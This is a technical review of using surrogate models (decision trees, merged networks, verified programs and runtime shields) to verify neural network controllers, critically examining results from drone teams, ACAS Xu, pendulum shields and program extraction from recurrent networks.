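*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three neurons. On the chosen input domain, two of them are always 0 and the third is between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The surrogate replaces them with that interval. For each input, it outputs a range that contains the original network's output. The ranges hold only on the chosen domain, so a wider domain requires a new surrogate.

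Elboher, Isac and colleagues want an independent program to be able to check the whole argument, because verifiers can have bugs. The first part of their proof shows that the surrogate satisfies the property, and the second shows that it covers the original network. Marabou can already produce the first part, and they contribute rules for the second. They describe this as work in progress and haven't yet tested it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons in the same way to find explanations of a network's decisions that come with a proof.

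### Easier to verify but not to read

A surrogate that a solver can handle easily may still be hard for a person to understand. In an exact tree, a single test, such as whether 0.31a − 1.27b + 0.08c is above 0.4, can involve every input, and the tree may have thousands of leaves. Monke and colleagues warn that their trees may be too complex to understand, and instead use them to calculate how much each input matters. Preto and Finger give a similar warning about large logical formulas.

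Merged networks are no easier to understand than the original networks. A merged neuron may stand for dozens of others that have nothing in common except the direction in which they push the output. An over-approximation is also a poor guide to what the network does on a particular input, because their outputs can be far apart. In the example, the surrogate output 12 and the network output 7.

A small distilled tree is usually easier to read, but it is not guaranteed to match the network. A team that needs both an explanation and a proof may therefore need two surrogates, and should make clear which one the proof is about.

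## Carrying a guarantee back when the model makes many decisions in a row

A surrogate that chooses the same action as the original network on every input also produces the same runs, so a proof about its runs holds for the network over runs of any length. A weaker match between the two gives less assurance as decisions accumulate. As with behaviour cloning, one different action can lead to unfamiliar states, where the surrogate is more likely to choose differently again.

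An imitator that errs on a share ε of the states its teacher visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs for T steps by itself, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of how errors accumulate. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step run and never recovers from its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.1% and T = 200, summing over t gives an average of about 19 spoiled steps per run. If each error affected only its own step, the average would be 0.2.

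### A team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, is a good test of how useful high fidelity is over many decisions in a row. A team of simulated drones moves around a 20 × 20 grid to capture three targets. Each drone uses a neural network policy to choose one of five moves and can exchange messages with drones up to 8 cells away. A run lasts at most 200 steps.

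Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's network into a decision tree. Trees that used the 14 raw measurements matched the networks on only 78.2% of decisions. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the trees for a team of five matched the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Given the probability of every possible transition, PRISM computes the probability of an event, such as a collision, over all possible runs. It tracks whole numbers here, so they replaced questions such as "is the distance at most 3.5?" with "is the squared distance at most 12?".

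The model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The two properties it failed concerned performance. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs instead of the required 50%, and divided up their roles in 68.8% instead of 75%.

### From fidelity to a bound on collisions

These results are about the trees rather than the networks that fly the drones. Farooq and Iqbal state a bound that connects the two and has a short derivation.

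Take one drone first. Start the tree and the network in the same state, and expose both to the same random events. While they choose the same actions, their runs are identical. If the network's run ends in a collision, then either the tree's run does too or the two disagreed at some earlier step. Therefore

p(network) ≤ p(surrogate) + P(at least one disagreement).

Let H be the horizon, the number of decisions in a run, and let ε be the disagreement rate averaged over those decisions. The chance of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is H·ε. This gives

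p(network) ≤ p(surrogate) + H·ε.

The added term grows with H rather than H² because each run that contains a disagreement is assumed to end in a collision and is counted once, however many mistakes follow.

The rate ε has to be measured on states sampled evenly across complete runs. Runs from either model will work, because both models follow the same path until they first disagree.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the network, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. A full-length run also contains 4.2 disagreements on average. If disagreements were independent, only about 1.4% of such runs would contain none.

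To prove the 1% limit, the added term could be at most 0.01 − 0.003 = 0.007. The disagreement rate would then have to be at most

0.007 / 200 = 0.000035, or 0.0035%,

which is 600 times lower than the measured rate. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 86,000 independent decisions without a disagreement. Even a perfect score on the study's 20,000 held-out decisions would have left a limit of 0.015%, which adds 3 percentage points over 200 steps.

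As before, counting runs is safer than counting decisions. If 429 independent runs contain no disagreement, the 3/n rule limits the share of runs with a disagreement to 0.7%. These runs contain about 86,000 decisions, so the amount of simulation is the same.

### Five drones and a model of their neighbours

With five drones, the two sets of runs stay identical only while all five trees agree with their networks. A run then has 1,000 decisions, and the added term is 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21. The disagreement rate would have to fall to 0.0007%, and showing that takes about 429,000 agreeing decisions. Counting whole runs instead still takes 429 runs, but all 1,000 decisions in each run have to match.

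Deeper trees won't close a gap of that size. When Farooq and Iqbal raised the maximum depth from 15 questions to 20, fidelity rose only from 97.9% to 98.3%.

The bound also requires p(surrogate) to be exact or an upper limit. The 0.3% figure is neither, because it comes from a model that differs from the trees in two ways.

First, at each leaf the model takes the tree's action with a probability based on how often held-out examples in that leaf had the same action, and otherwise picks another action at random. Removing this randomness has little effect here, changing the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%.

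The treatment of neighbouring drones is a bigger problem. Five drones together have too many states for PRISM, so Farooq and Iqbal check two at a time and add up the collision probabilities of all ten pairs. The sum is a valid upper bound on the chance that any pair collides. But in each check, the remaining drones follow random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal sorted situations into 48 types, four of which never occurred in those runs.

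Halving the number of runs moved the collision figure by 0.08 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal treat this as the largest possible error for one pair, multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, and get 1.68 points. They conclude that the total stays well below 1%, but 1.68 points is already above that before adding the 0.41% they computed for seven drones. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, which also exceeds the limit.

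That calculation may be too harsh. The 0.08 appears to be a change in the total for all pairs, and it is larger than the collision probability of any single pair in the team of seven, which was at most 0.042%. But a sensitivity test can't give a worst-case error, so the 0.3% is an estimate. It is probably a decent one, because for three drones, where PRISM could check the whole team together, the pairwise method gave 0.12% and the joint model gave 0.10%.

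Farooq and Iqbal also outline a stricter method that would replace each estimated probability with a range. They expect it to raise the collision figure to about 0.8%. That would leave only 0.2 percentage points for disagreements, and it would take 1,500 runs with no disagreements to show that they are that rare.

### Simulating the network instead

Because the bound is useless at this fidelity, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and compared the results with the model's.

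| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation | Stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| Leaving the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Keeping a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| Capturing all targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
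| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The paper describes the safety differences as within the 95% intervals, but all six differences in the table are larger than their intervals, so the tree model and the networks behave differently. This difference was harmless here because the networks did better in every row and the verdicts are the same, but the method doesn't ensure that it would be harmless on another task.

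Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to where the disagreements occur, since only 7% are in states where another drone is within two cells. But five drones have about 21 disagreements in a full-length run, and 7% of 21 is about 1.5, so a typical full-length run could still contain one close to another drone.

Once somebody has simulated the networks, the trees add almost nothing to the collision claim. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 runs means about 20 collisions. If the runs are independent, the networks' true rate is below roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, far under the 1% limit. This argument doesn't need the trees, the neighbour model or a bound on disagreements.

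A model checker can compute probabilities far too small to measure by simulation, such as one collision in a billion runs. But carrying such a figure over to the network by sampling would take about three billion runs without a disagreement between the network and the tree, and three billion runs of the network without a collision would establish the claim directly. The trees are more useful for understanding the policy. For example, they helped Farooq and Iqbal explain why the drones divided up their roles less often than required.

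### Model checking without a surrogate

If the environment has a manageable number of states, a model checker can use the network itself. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, describes a tool that works as follows:

1. Start in the initial state and run the network to get its action.
2. Add every state that could follow, with its probability.
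3. Run the network on each new state, and repeat until no new states appear.
4. Give the resulting model to a model checker, which computes the probability of each event.

The result describes the network's own decisions, so there is no H·ε to add. The size of the network hardly matters, because the tool runs it only once per state. The main limit is the number of states the network can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026) reports using the tool on a network with three layers of 256 neurons, trained on runs of up to 200 steps to manage a stock of blood platelets.

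The answers are exact only for the model of the environment, which in the sepsis study comes from about 17,000 patient records. Gross's policy achieved the best survival probability possible in the model, but further analysis showed that it relied mainly on earlier doses rather than the patient's condition. It might therefore fail on patients unlike those in the data.

Farooq and Iqbal considered this approach and rejected it because existing tools can't handle a team of communicating agents. That is a fair reason to use a surrogate, but for a single agent with a finite list of states, it makes sense to try verifying the original network first.

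### When a surrogate gets more out of the same simulations

A surrogate can still help when the network takes camera images as input, because no verifier can follow every possible image through a control loop. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) distil this kind of network into smaller ones that instead take physical measurements, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. They train the smaller networks to imitate the original, using images paired with measurements from the same moment.

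A verifier computes the small network's reachable set, which contains every state the network could bring the system to. Geng and colleagues then run the small network and the original from 60 random starting states in a small region and record the largest distance between the two runs for each start. They enlarge the reachable set by the third largest of these distances. If the enlarged set lies inside the target area, they report the region as safe.

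The choice of 58 comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the distances are distributed. For a new random start, the distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 61, so it is at most the 58th smallest with probability at least 58/61, or about 95%.

This guarantee applies to one random start, so up to about 5% of the starts in a region could lead outside the enlarged set. Geng and colleagues claim a 95% probability that the enlarged set contains every run from the region, but their argument doesn't establish this stronger claim.

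Geng and colleagues also tried bounding the difference between the two networks' actions and adding that bound at every step. For comparison, they applied conformal prediction to simulations of the original network, without a surrogate. The table shows the share of truly safe regions that each method identified as safe when the team used several small networks for different regions.

| System | Simulation only | Surrogates, difference between runs | Surrogates, difference between actions |
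|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

With the same amount of simulation, the surrogates and the difference between runs confirmed more of the safe regions on all three systems. The verifier already accounts for how different starting states move, so the samples only have to cover the remaining difference between the two networks. The gain came at a small cost in reliability. For the mountain car, about 2% of the "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with under 1% for simulation only. (Geng and colleagues decided which regions were truly safe from ten simulated runs in each, so these percentages are approximate too.)

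Adding an allowance for the difference between actions at every step did worse than simulation alone on two systems, because the allowances add up over the run. But this is the version that can become a proof, if a proved bound on the difference replaces the sampled one.

### Adding a gap bound at every step

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, use a gap bound in this way for controllers that output a number, such as an acceleration. They compute the bound with the merged network from their earlier work, then repeat these steps for each decision:

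1. Take the set of states that the system could be in.
2. Compute every command that the surrogate could give in those states.
3. Enlarge this set of commands by the gap bound, so that it also contains every command the original network could give.
4. Compute every state that the system could reach under any of these commands before the next decision.

If no reachable state is unsafe, the original network is safe over the whole horizon. This argument requires only that the gap bound hold for every input that can occur during the run. It does not rely on sampling or on any assumption about how often the models agree.

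One example is a cruise controller that has to keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The original network has five layers of 20 neurons, and the surrogate has two layers of five. The bound on the gap between their outputs is 1.0234, in the same units as the commanded acceleration. The controller makes a decision every 0.01 seconds, so three seconds of driving take 300 decisions. Computing the reachable sets took 12.355 seconds with the original network and 1.099 seconds with the surrogate.

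Step 3 of the published method has an error. It enlarges the commands by half the gap bound, but the paper defines that bound as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs, so the full amount is necessary. If the surrogate always output 0 and the original network always output 1, the gap would be 1, and enlarging the surrogate's output by 0.5 would miss the original network's output. The method therefore does not prove that the reported sets cover the original network.

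The correction is easy to make, and a rough calculation shows how much safety margin it uses up. In the paper's equations, the car's acceleration follows the command with a short delay. If the network commands 1.0234 m/s² more than the surrogate for the whole three seconds, the car travels about 3.3 metres further and ends up 2.6 m/s faster, ignoring air resistance and any reaction by the controller. Since the required distance grows by 1.4 metres for each extra metre per second, it rises by about 3.6 metres. The full gap uses up about 7 metres of safety margin, and half the gap about 3.5.

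The cars start at least 83 metres apart and need to be about 52 metres apart at that speed, so the correction probably wouldn't change the verdict in this example. Over ten seconds, though, the same calculation gives a correction of about 60 metres, almost twice the initial margin of 31 metres, so a gap bound that is good enough for three seconds can be too loose to be useful over the longer period.

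In general, the growth depends on whether the system corrects small differences or amplifies them. Suppose the gap can shift the next state by at most e, and each step multiplies any existing difference between the two runs by at most L. After H steps the difference is at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

| L | Limit on the difference after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10e |
| 1 | 200e |
| 1.05 | about 346,000e |

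A surrogate is therefore much easier to use for a system that settles by itself than for one that drifts or tips over. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which an imitator's actual error, not just a cautious bound on it, can grow exponentially, by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling.

The 1.099 seconds for the cruise controller exclude the time spent training the surrogate and computing the gap bound, and verifying the original network took only 12 seconds. A cruise controller of the same size is now a standard benchmark for tools that verify the loop directly, with a wider range of starting positions and a horizon of five seconds, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The set-based method would be more valuable for a network too large for these tools,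 but the gap bound is also harder to prove for such a network.

### Collisions in a compressed collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu networks are themselves compressed copies of a lookup table that the aircraft collision-avoidance system originally used. The table holds scores for five possible instructions (two strengths of left turn, two of right turn, and "clear of conflict") in 120 million situations. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes.

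The network chose a different instruction from the table in 2.02% of the situations, so its fidelity was close to that of the drone trees. A full encounter can last a minute or more, with a decision every second, so H·ε is above 1 here too. Julian and colleagues therefore relied on simulation. In 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0127% with the network and 0.0155% with the table. They later split the network into 45 smaller ones to make it faster, and the final version again did slightly better than the table on this measure.

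By then, verifiers could also prove single-decision properties for many of the networks. But a sensible instruction at each moment doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters, generously assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

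Bak and Tran round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. They start from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height within 500 feet of each other, and work backwards one second at a time. At each step, they run the networks on the rounded states to find which earlier states could have led there. If the chain reaches a state outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, it forms a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision. They then replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

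The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replays using the original networks confirmed collisions. In one encounter, the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. At the switch, the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to the network.

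Such encounters are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at constant height, an average of 17 in 1.5 million ended in a near-collision. When the height difference changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained no near-collisions. In 150 million simulations at constant height, no collision occurred with the aircraft using the system flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

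These results don't contradict the earlier simulations, because the networks can have a lower average collision rate than the table and still cause some collisions that wouldn't have happened without them. It is unclear how much the compression is to blame, because Bak and Tran didn't test the lookup table, which might fail in some of the same encounters. In one of their examples, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way.

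They did prove a guarantee for a narrower range of conditions. If the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system never allows a near-collision at the one-second checks. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a case where the original networks led to a collision.

The rounded system is also a surrogate, so its proof doesn't automatically cover the networks without rounding. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the controller in use is the one they verified, though it might perform slightly worse.

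## Running the surrogate itself or using it as a safety monitor

Bak and Tran suggest flying the rounded controller they verified, which removes the need to show that the proof also holds for the original network. A team that wants to keep the network can instead run a verified program beside it that takes over when the network's next action might be unsafe.

### What the surrogate costs in performance

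A surrogate usually performs somewhat worse than its original network, but the gap varies widely. On HalfCheetah, the VIPER tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted scored about 4% less than its network, while Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 44% less. Ringer and Tokic's tree still scored higher than the VIPER tree, with about a fifth as many leaves, because it came from a much stronger network. The two teams may have used different versions of the task, however. For someone choosing a controller, the surrogate's own score matters more than how close it comes to its network's score.

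Whether a loss of reward is acceptable depends on what the task requires. On Walker2d, the two-legged robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned less than half of its network's reward. Its average of 1,815 points still exceeded the 1,500 they had set as the level that indicates steady walking, but its score varied by about 1,061 points either way. The tree would miss the 2,000-point threshold that Kohler and colleagues set for this robot.

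A small surrogate may fail on harder tasks. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input measurements, none of Kohler and colleagues' surrogates reached the score that counted as solving it. The largest trees they tried had about 128 nodes, so a bigger one might succeed, but it would also take longer to verify. Heating a house is an easier task, and in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), trees with 3 to 31 questions approached the network's reward as they grew.

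### The network as a teacher

The usual reason for training a network that a surrogate will replace is that the network serves as the surrogate's teacher. Bastani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on distillation, argue that networks do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more.

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) wanted a linear formula that would keep a pendulum upright using only control actions between −1 and 1. Training the formula directly failed, despite many attempts to tune the process. When they used a trained network as a guide, they quickly found a formula that met the restriction.

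Copying a teacher, even the best policy, can also miss a smaller tree that does almost as well, as it would in Andriushchenko and colleagues' maze.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. A black box here is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin criticizes explanations rather than proofs, but those explanations are surrogates.

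Rudin argues that if a surrogate matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that matches 90% of the time is wrong about the original the other 10%, and users can't tell when.

A bound on the gap between the surrogate and the network avoids this dilemma, because it lets a proof about the surrogate carry over to the network without a perfect match. Where nobody has proved such a bound, Rudin's objection still applies.

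The argument also requires interpretable models that are good enough to use. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data with meaningful features. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one.

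Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that companies could lose profits under such rules, and that building a good interpretable model takes expertise and a lot of computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, supports the point about computation, because methods explicitly designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

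Some later measurements count against Rudin's view. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model trained on the same data. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The paper also finds that explanations of the black box revealed most of what the interpretable model would have shown, which it presents as evidence against Rudin's view but not as a refutation.

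Other evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate by only a limited amount. A second study, of real policy decisions, found no direct trade-off and found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges that pessimism about explaining black boxes now prevails in medicine.

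A loss of one or two percentage points is often acceptable if it allows a proof about the deployed model. But these comparisons involve prediction tasks, mostly on tabular data. In control tasks the loss can be far larger, as in Walker2d, which makes the case for keeping the network stronger.

### A verified program that can override the network

Zhu and colleagues keep the network and add a shield, a verified program that replaces the network's action whenever that action would take the system out of a region proved safe. They build it as follows:

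1. Choose a form for the program, such as a weighted sum of the measurements, and set all the weights to zero.
2. Run the program in simulation and score it by how closely its actions match the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. Try small random changes to the weights and move towards better scores.
3. Look for an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves while the program controls it. The set must contain the starting states and no unsafe states.
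4. If the search fails, go back to step 2 with a smaller group of starting states. If it succeeds but leaves some starting states uncovered, build another program for those. Stop when the invariants together cover every starting state.

For a pendulum that has to stay upright, step 2 produced the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The formula gives a push back towards the centre, which gets stronger the further the pendulum leans or the faster it falls.

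In step 3, a solver looks for a polynomial E such that

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s,
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s, and
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

Under the program, E starts at or below zero and can't rise, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The invariant is the set of states where E(s) ≤ 0.

At runtime, the shield predicts the next state s′ that the network's action would produce. If E(s′) ≤ 0, the shield allows that action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action.

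Suppose the state is a single number x, and an action a changes it to x + a. The system starts with x between −1 and 1, and it is unsafe if x goes below −2 or above 2. The program a = −x/2 halves x at every step, so E(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. At x = 0.8, a network action of −0.3 would lead to 0.5, so the shield allows it. An action of 0.5 would lead to 1.3, so the shield uses the program's action of −0.4 instead, and x becomes 0.4.

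That override was unnecessary, because 1.3 is safe and the program could have brought the system back from there. The larger invariant given by E(x) = x² − 4 would have allowed the network's action.

### What the shield guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove that the network and shield together never reach an unsafe state. The system starts inside the invariant. At each step, the shield allows the network's action only after checking that it keeps the system inside. Otherwise, the shield uses the program's action, which is proven to keep the system inside. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would hold even if the network chose its actions at random.

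The guarantee depends on the model of the environment, which both the proof and the shield's predictions use. Zhu and colleagues approximate the pendulum's equations with polynomials and divide time into 0.01-second steps. If the real pendulum moves differently, or a sensor reports the wrong angle, the system can leave the invariant without warning from the shield.

The proof for the program can allow for disturbances such as wind within fixed limits, but Zhu and colleagues estimate those limits statistically. Their published algorithm also checks only one predicted next state for the network's action. In the one-number example, an action of 0.1 at x = 0.8 passes the check because the predicted state is 0.9, but a disturbance of 0.2 would then push x to 1.1, outside the invariant. A sound shield would have to check every next state that a permitted disturbance could cause.

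A shield's safety proof covers only the environment it was built for, so a changed environment needs a new shield. When Zhu and colleagues moved a trained network to a pendulum that was 0.3 kg heavier, the network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in under ten minutes, and it prevented the failures. But someone has to notice the extra weight before they can build a new shield for it.

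The proof also covers only safety. A shielded car could stay on the road forever without reaching its destination.

### How often the shield intervened

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, running each 1,000 times for 5,000 steps per run. In seven of them, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

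| System | Failures without shield | Overrides with shield | Extra running time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
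| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure, usually with very few overrides. In another test, with a pendulum limited to 30°, it prevented 41 failures by overriding 414 of 5 million decisions, or about one in 12,000.

The platoon needed far more overrides than it had failures because the network often chose another unsafe action right after being corrected. For the oscillator, about a quarter of the overrides didn't prevent an unsafe decision.

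A team can use these results to decide whether to keep the network. In a test with an electric motor, the program alone settled in 12.2 steps and the shielded network in 11.9, so running the program would be simpler and almost as good. For cart-pole, the program took nearly three times as long as the shielded network.

A more complicated invariant can allow more of the network's actions, but the shield takes longer to evaluate it. For the self-driving car, raising the degree of E from 4 to 8 reduced overrides by only 4% but increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

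### Overriding every disagreement

A simpler monitor would replace the network's action with the surrogate's whenever the two disagree. The system would then always carry out the surrogate's action, so it would behave the same as the surrogate alone but use more computation.

To benefit from the network, a monitor has to allow some disagreements, and the surrogate's own proof doesn't show that those are safe. Zhu and colleagues fill this gap by checking the next state. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, use a threshold λ instead. Their tool, Aegis, compares the network's command c with the command K from a verified linear formula, and uses K whenever

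|c − K| > λ.

At λ = 0, this is the monitor that overrides every disagreement. For one pendulum, Aegis set λ to about 0.22.

On eight simulated systems, the networks alone failed in 7.9% of runs on average, and no runs failed with either Aegis or Zhu and colleagues' shield. Aegis overrode the networks an average of 313 times per 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for the older shield, and added less than half as much running time.

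This approach gives a weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues verify the linear formula using a linear approximation of the environment, but they don't prove that the formula and the network are safe together. Aegis chooses λ by testing values in simulation. When the researchers chose λ at random instead, 11.7% of runs failed, more than with no shield.

A safety proof for the combination may be possible, because the threshold ensures that the command reaching the system never differs from K's by more than λ. In the one-number example, the distance from zero after each step is at most |x|/2 + λ. It therefore never exceeds 1 or 2λ, whichever is larger, so any λ up to 1 is safe. For a real controller, a verifier could enlarge the surrogate's set of possible commands by λ at every step, as in the corrected version of Xiang and Shao's method.

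Aegis also kept only about an eighth of the networks' speed advantage over the linear formula. On average, the systems settled in 13.3 steps with the network alone, 25.1 with the linear formula alone and 23.6 with both. This loss is surprisingly large, given that there was on average less than one override in every three runs.

Shi and colleagues start from a classical controller and improve it with counterexamples, rather than training the formula to imitate the networks, because imitating an unsafe network could make the formula unsafe too. If a team had run the verified formula by itself, these eight systems would have settled only 1.5 steps later on average.

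## Surrogates for parts of language models

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, also propose running verified programs in place of neural networks, but for AI systems much more powerful than drone and cart-pole controllers. They want people to deploy powerful AI only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are good at learning, because training can improve their weights in small steps, but that ordinary code could do the same work once training is over. They propose letting a network discover how to do a task, extracting what it has learned into code, proving that the code meets the specification, and running only the code. Extraction would rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. They expect AI to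 do most of the extracting and proving. People would write the specification with AI's help, and a simple trusted program would check the proofs, as one existing proof checker does in only 300 lines.

### Objections about scale and specification

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, argues that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to extract code first. A harder problem for them, also raised in the talk, is that explicit software probably can't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using unverified networks for those tasks.

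Other objections concern the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety before they run. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the human body in detail over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The essay also points out that engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

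In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that proofs about them are possible, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter accepts this for narrow properties, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. But nobody knows how to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server.

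AI has become much better at writing proofs since 2023, so that step is now less of an obstacle. The specification problem remains, and it is still unclear how much of a network anyone can turn into code.

### Programs extracted from small recurrent networks

Tegmark was part of the team that built an early extraction tool called MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into a Python program:

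1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that makes no mistakes in a test.
2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler form that gives nearly the same answers, for example by rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the network's internal states as it runs and group them into clusters. If the clusters form a suitable pattern, label each one with bits or whole numbers.
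4. Find short formulas that turn the current label and the next input into the next label, and put them into a Python loop.

Suppose the internal state is a single number and its recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then treat the state as the whole number k. The result is much like the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks, except that it uses formulas instead of a list of states.

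MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Often it solved one task and failed on a close relative.

| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Adding binary numbers | Adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
| Whether the last 3 bits contain an odd number of ones | The same for the last 4 bits |
| Running total, modulo 3 | Running total, modulo 4 to 8 |
| Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | Largest or smallest number so far |
| Motion of an object on a spring | Motion of an object in a magnetic field |

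Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network performed perfectly in tests, so the 30 failures were failures of extraction. In some cases the internal states were too noisy, and a few entries in the table of labels came out wrong. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't represent.

The program for binary addition uses the method children learn in school. It adds two digits and the carry, writes down the result, and passes on a new carry. Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved it correct. The code they verified accepts only ten-digit binary numbers, although they describe the proof as covering any binary numbers.

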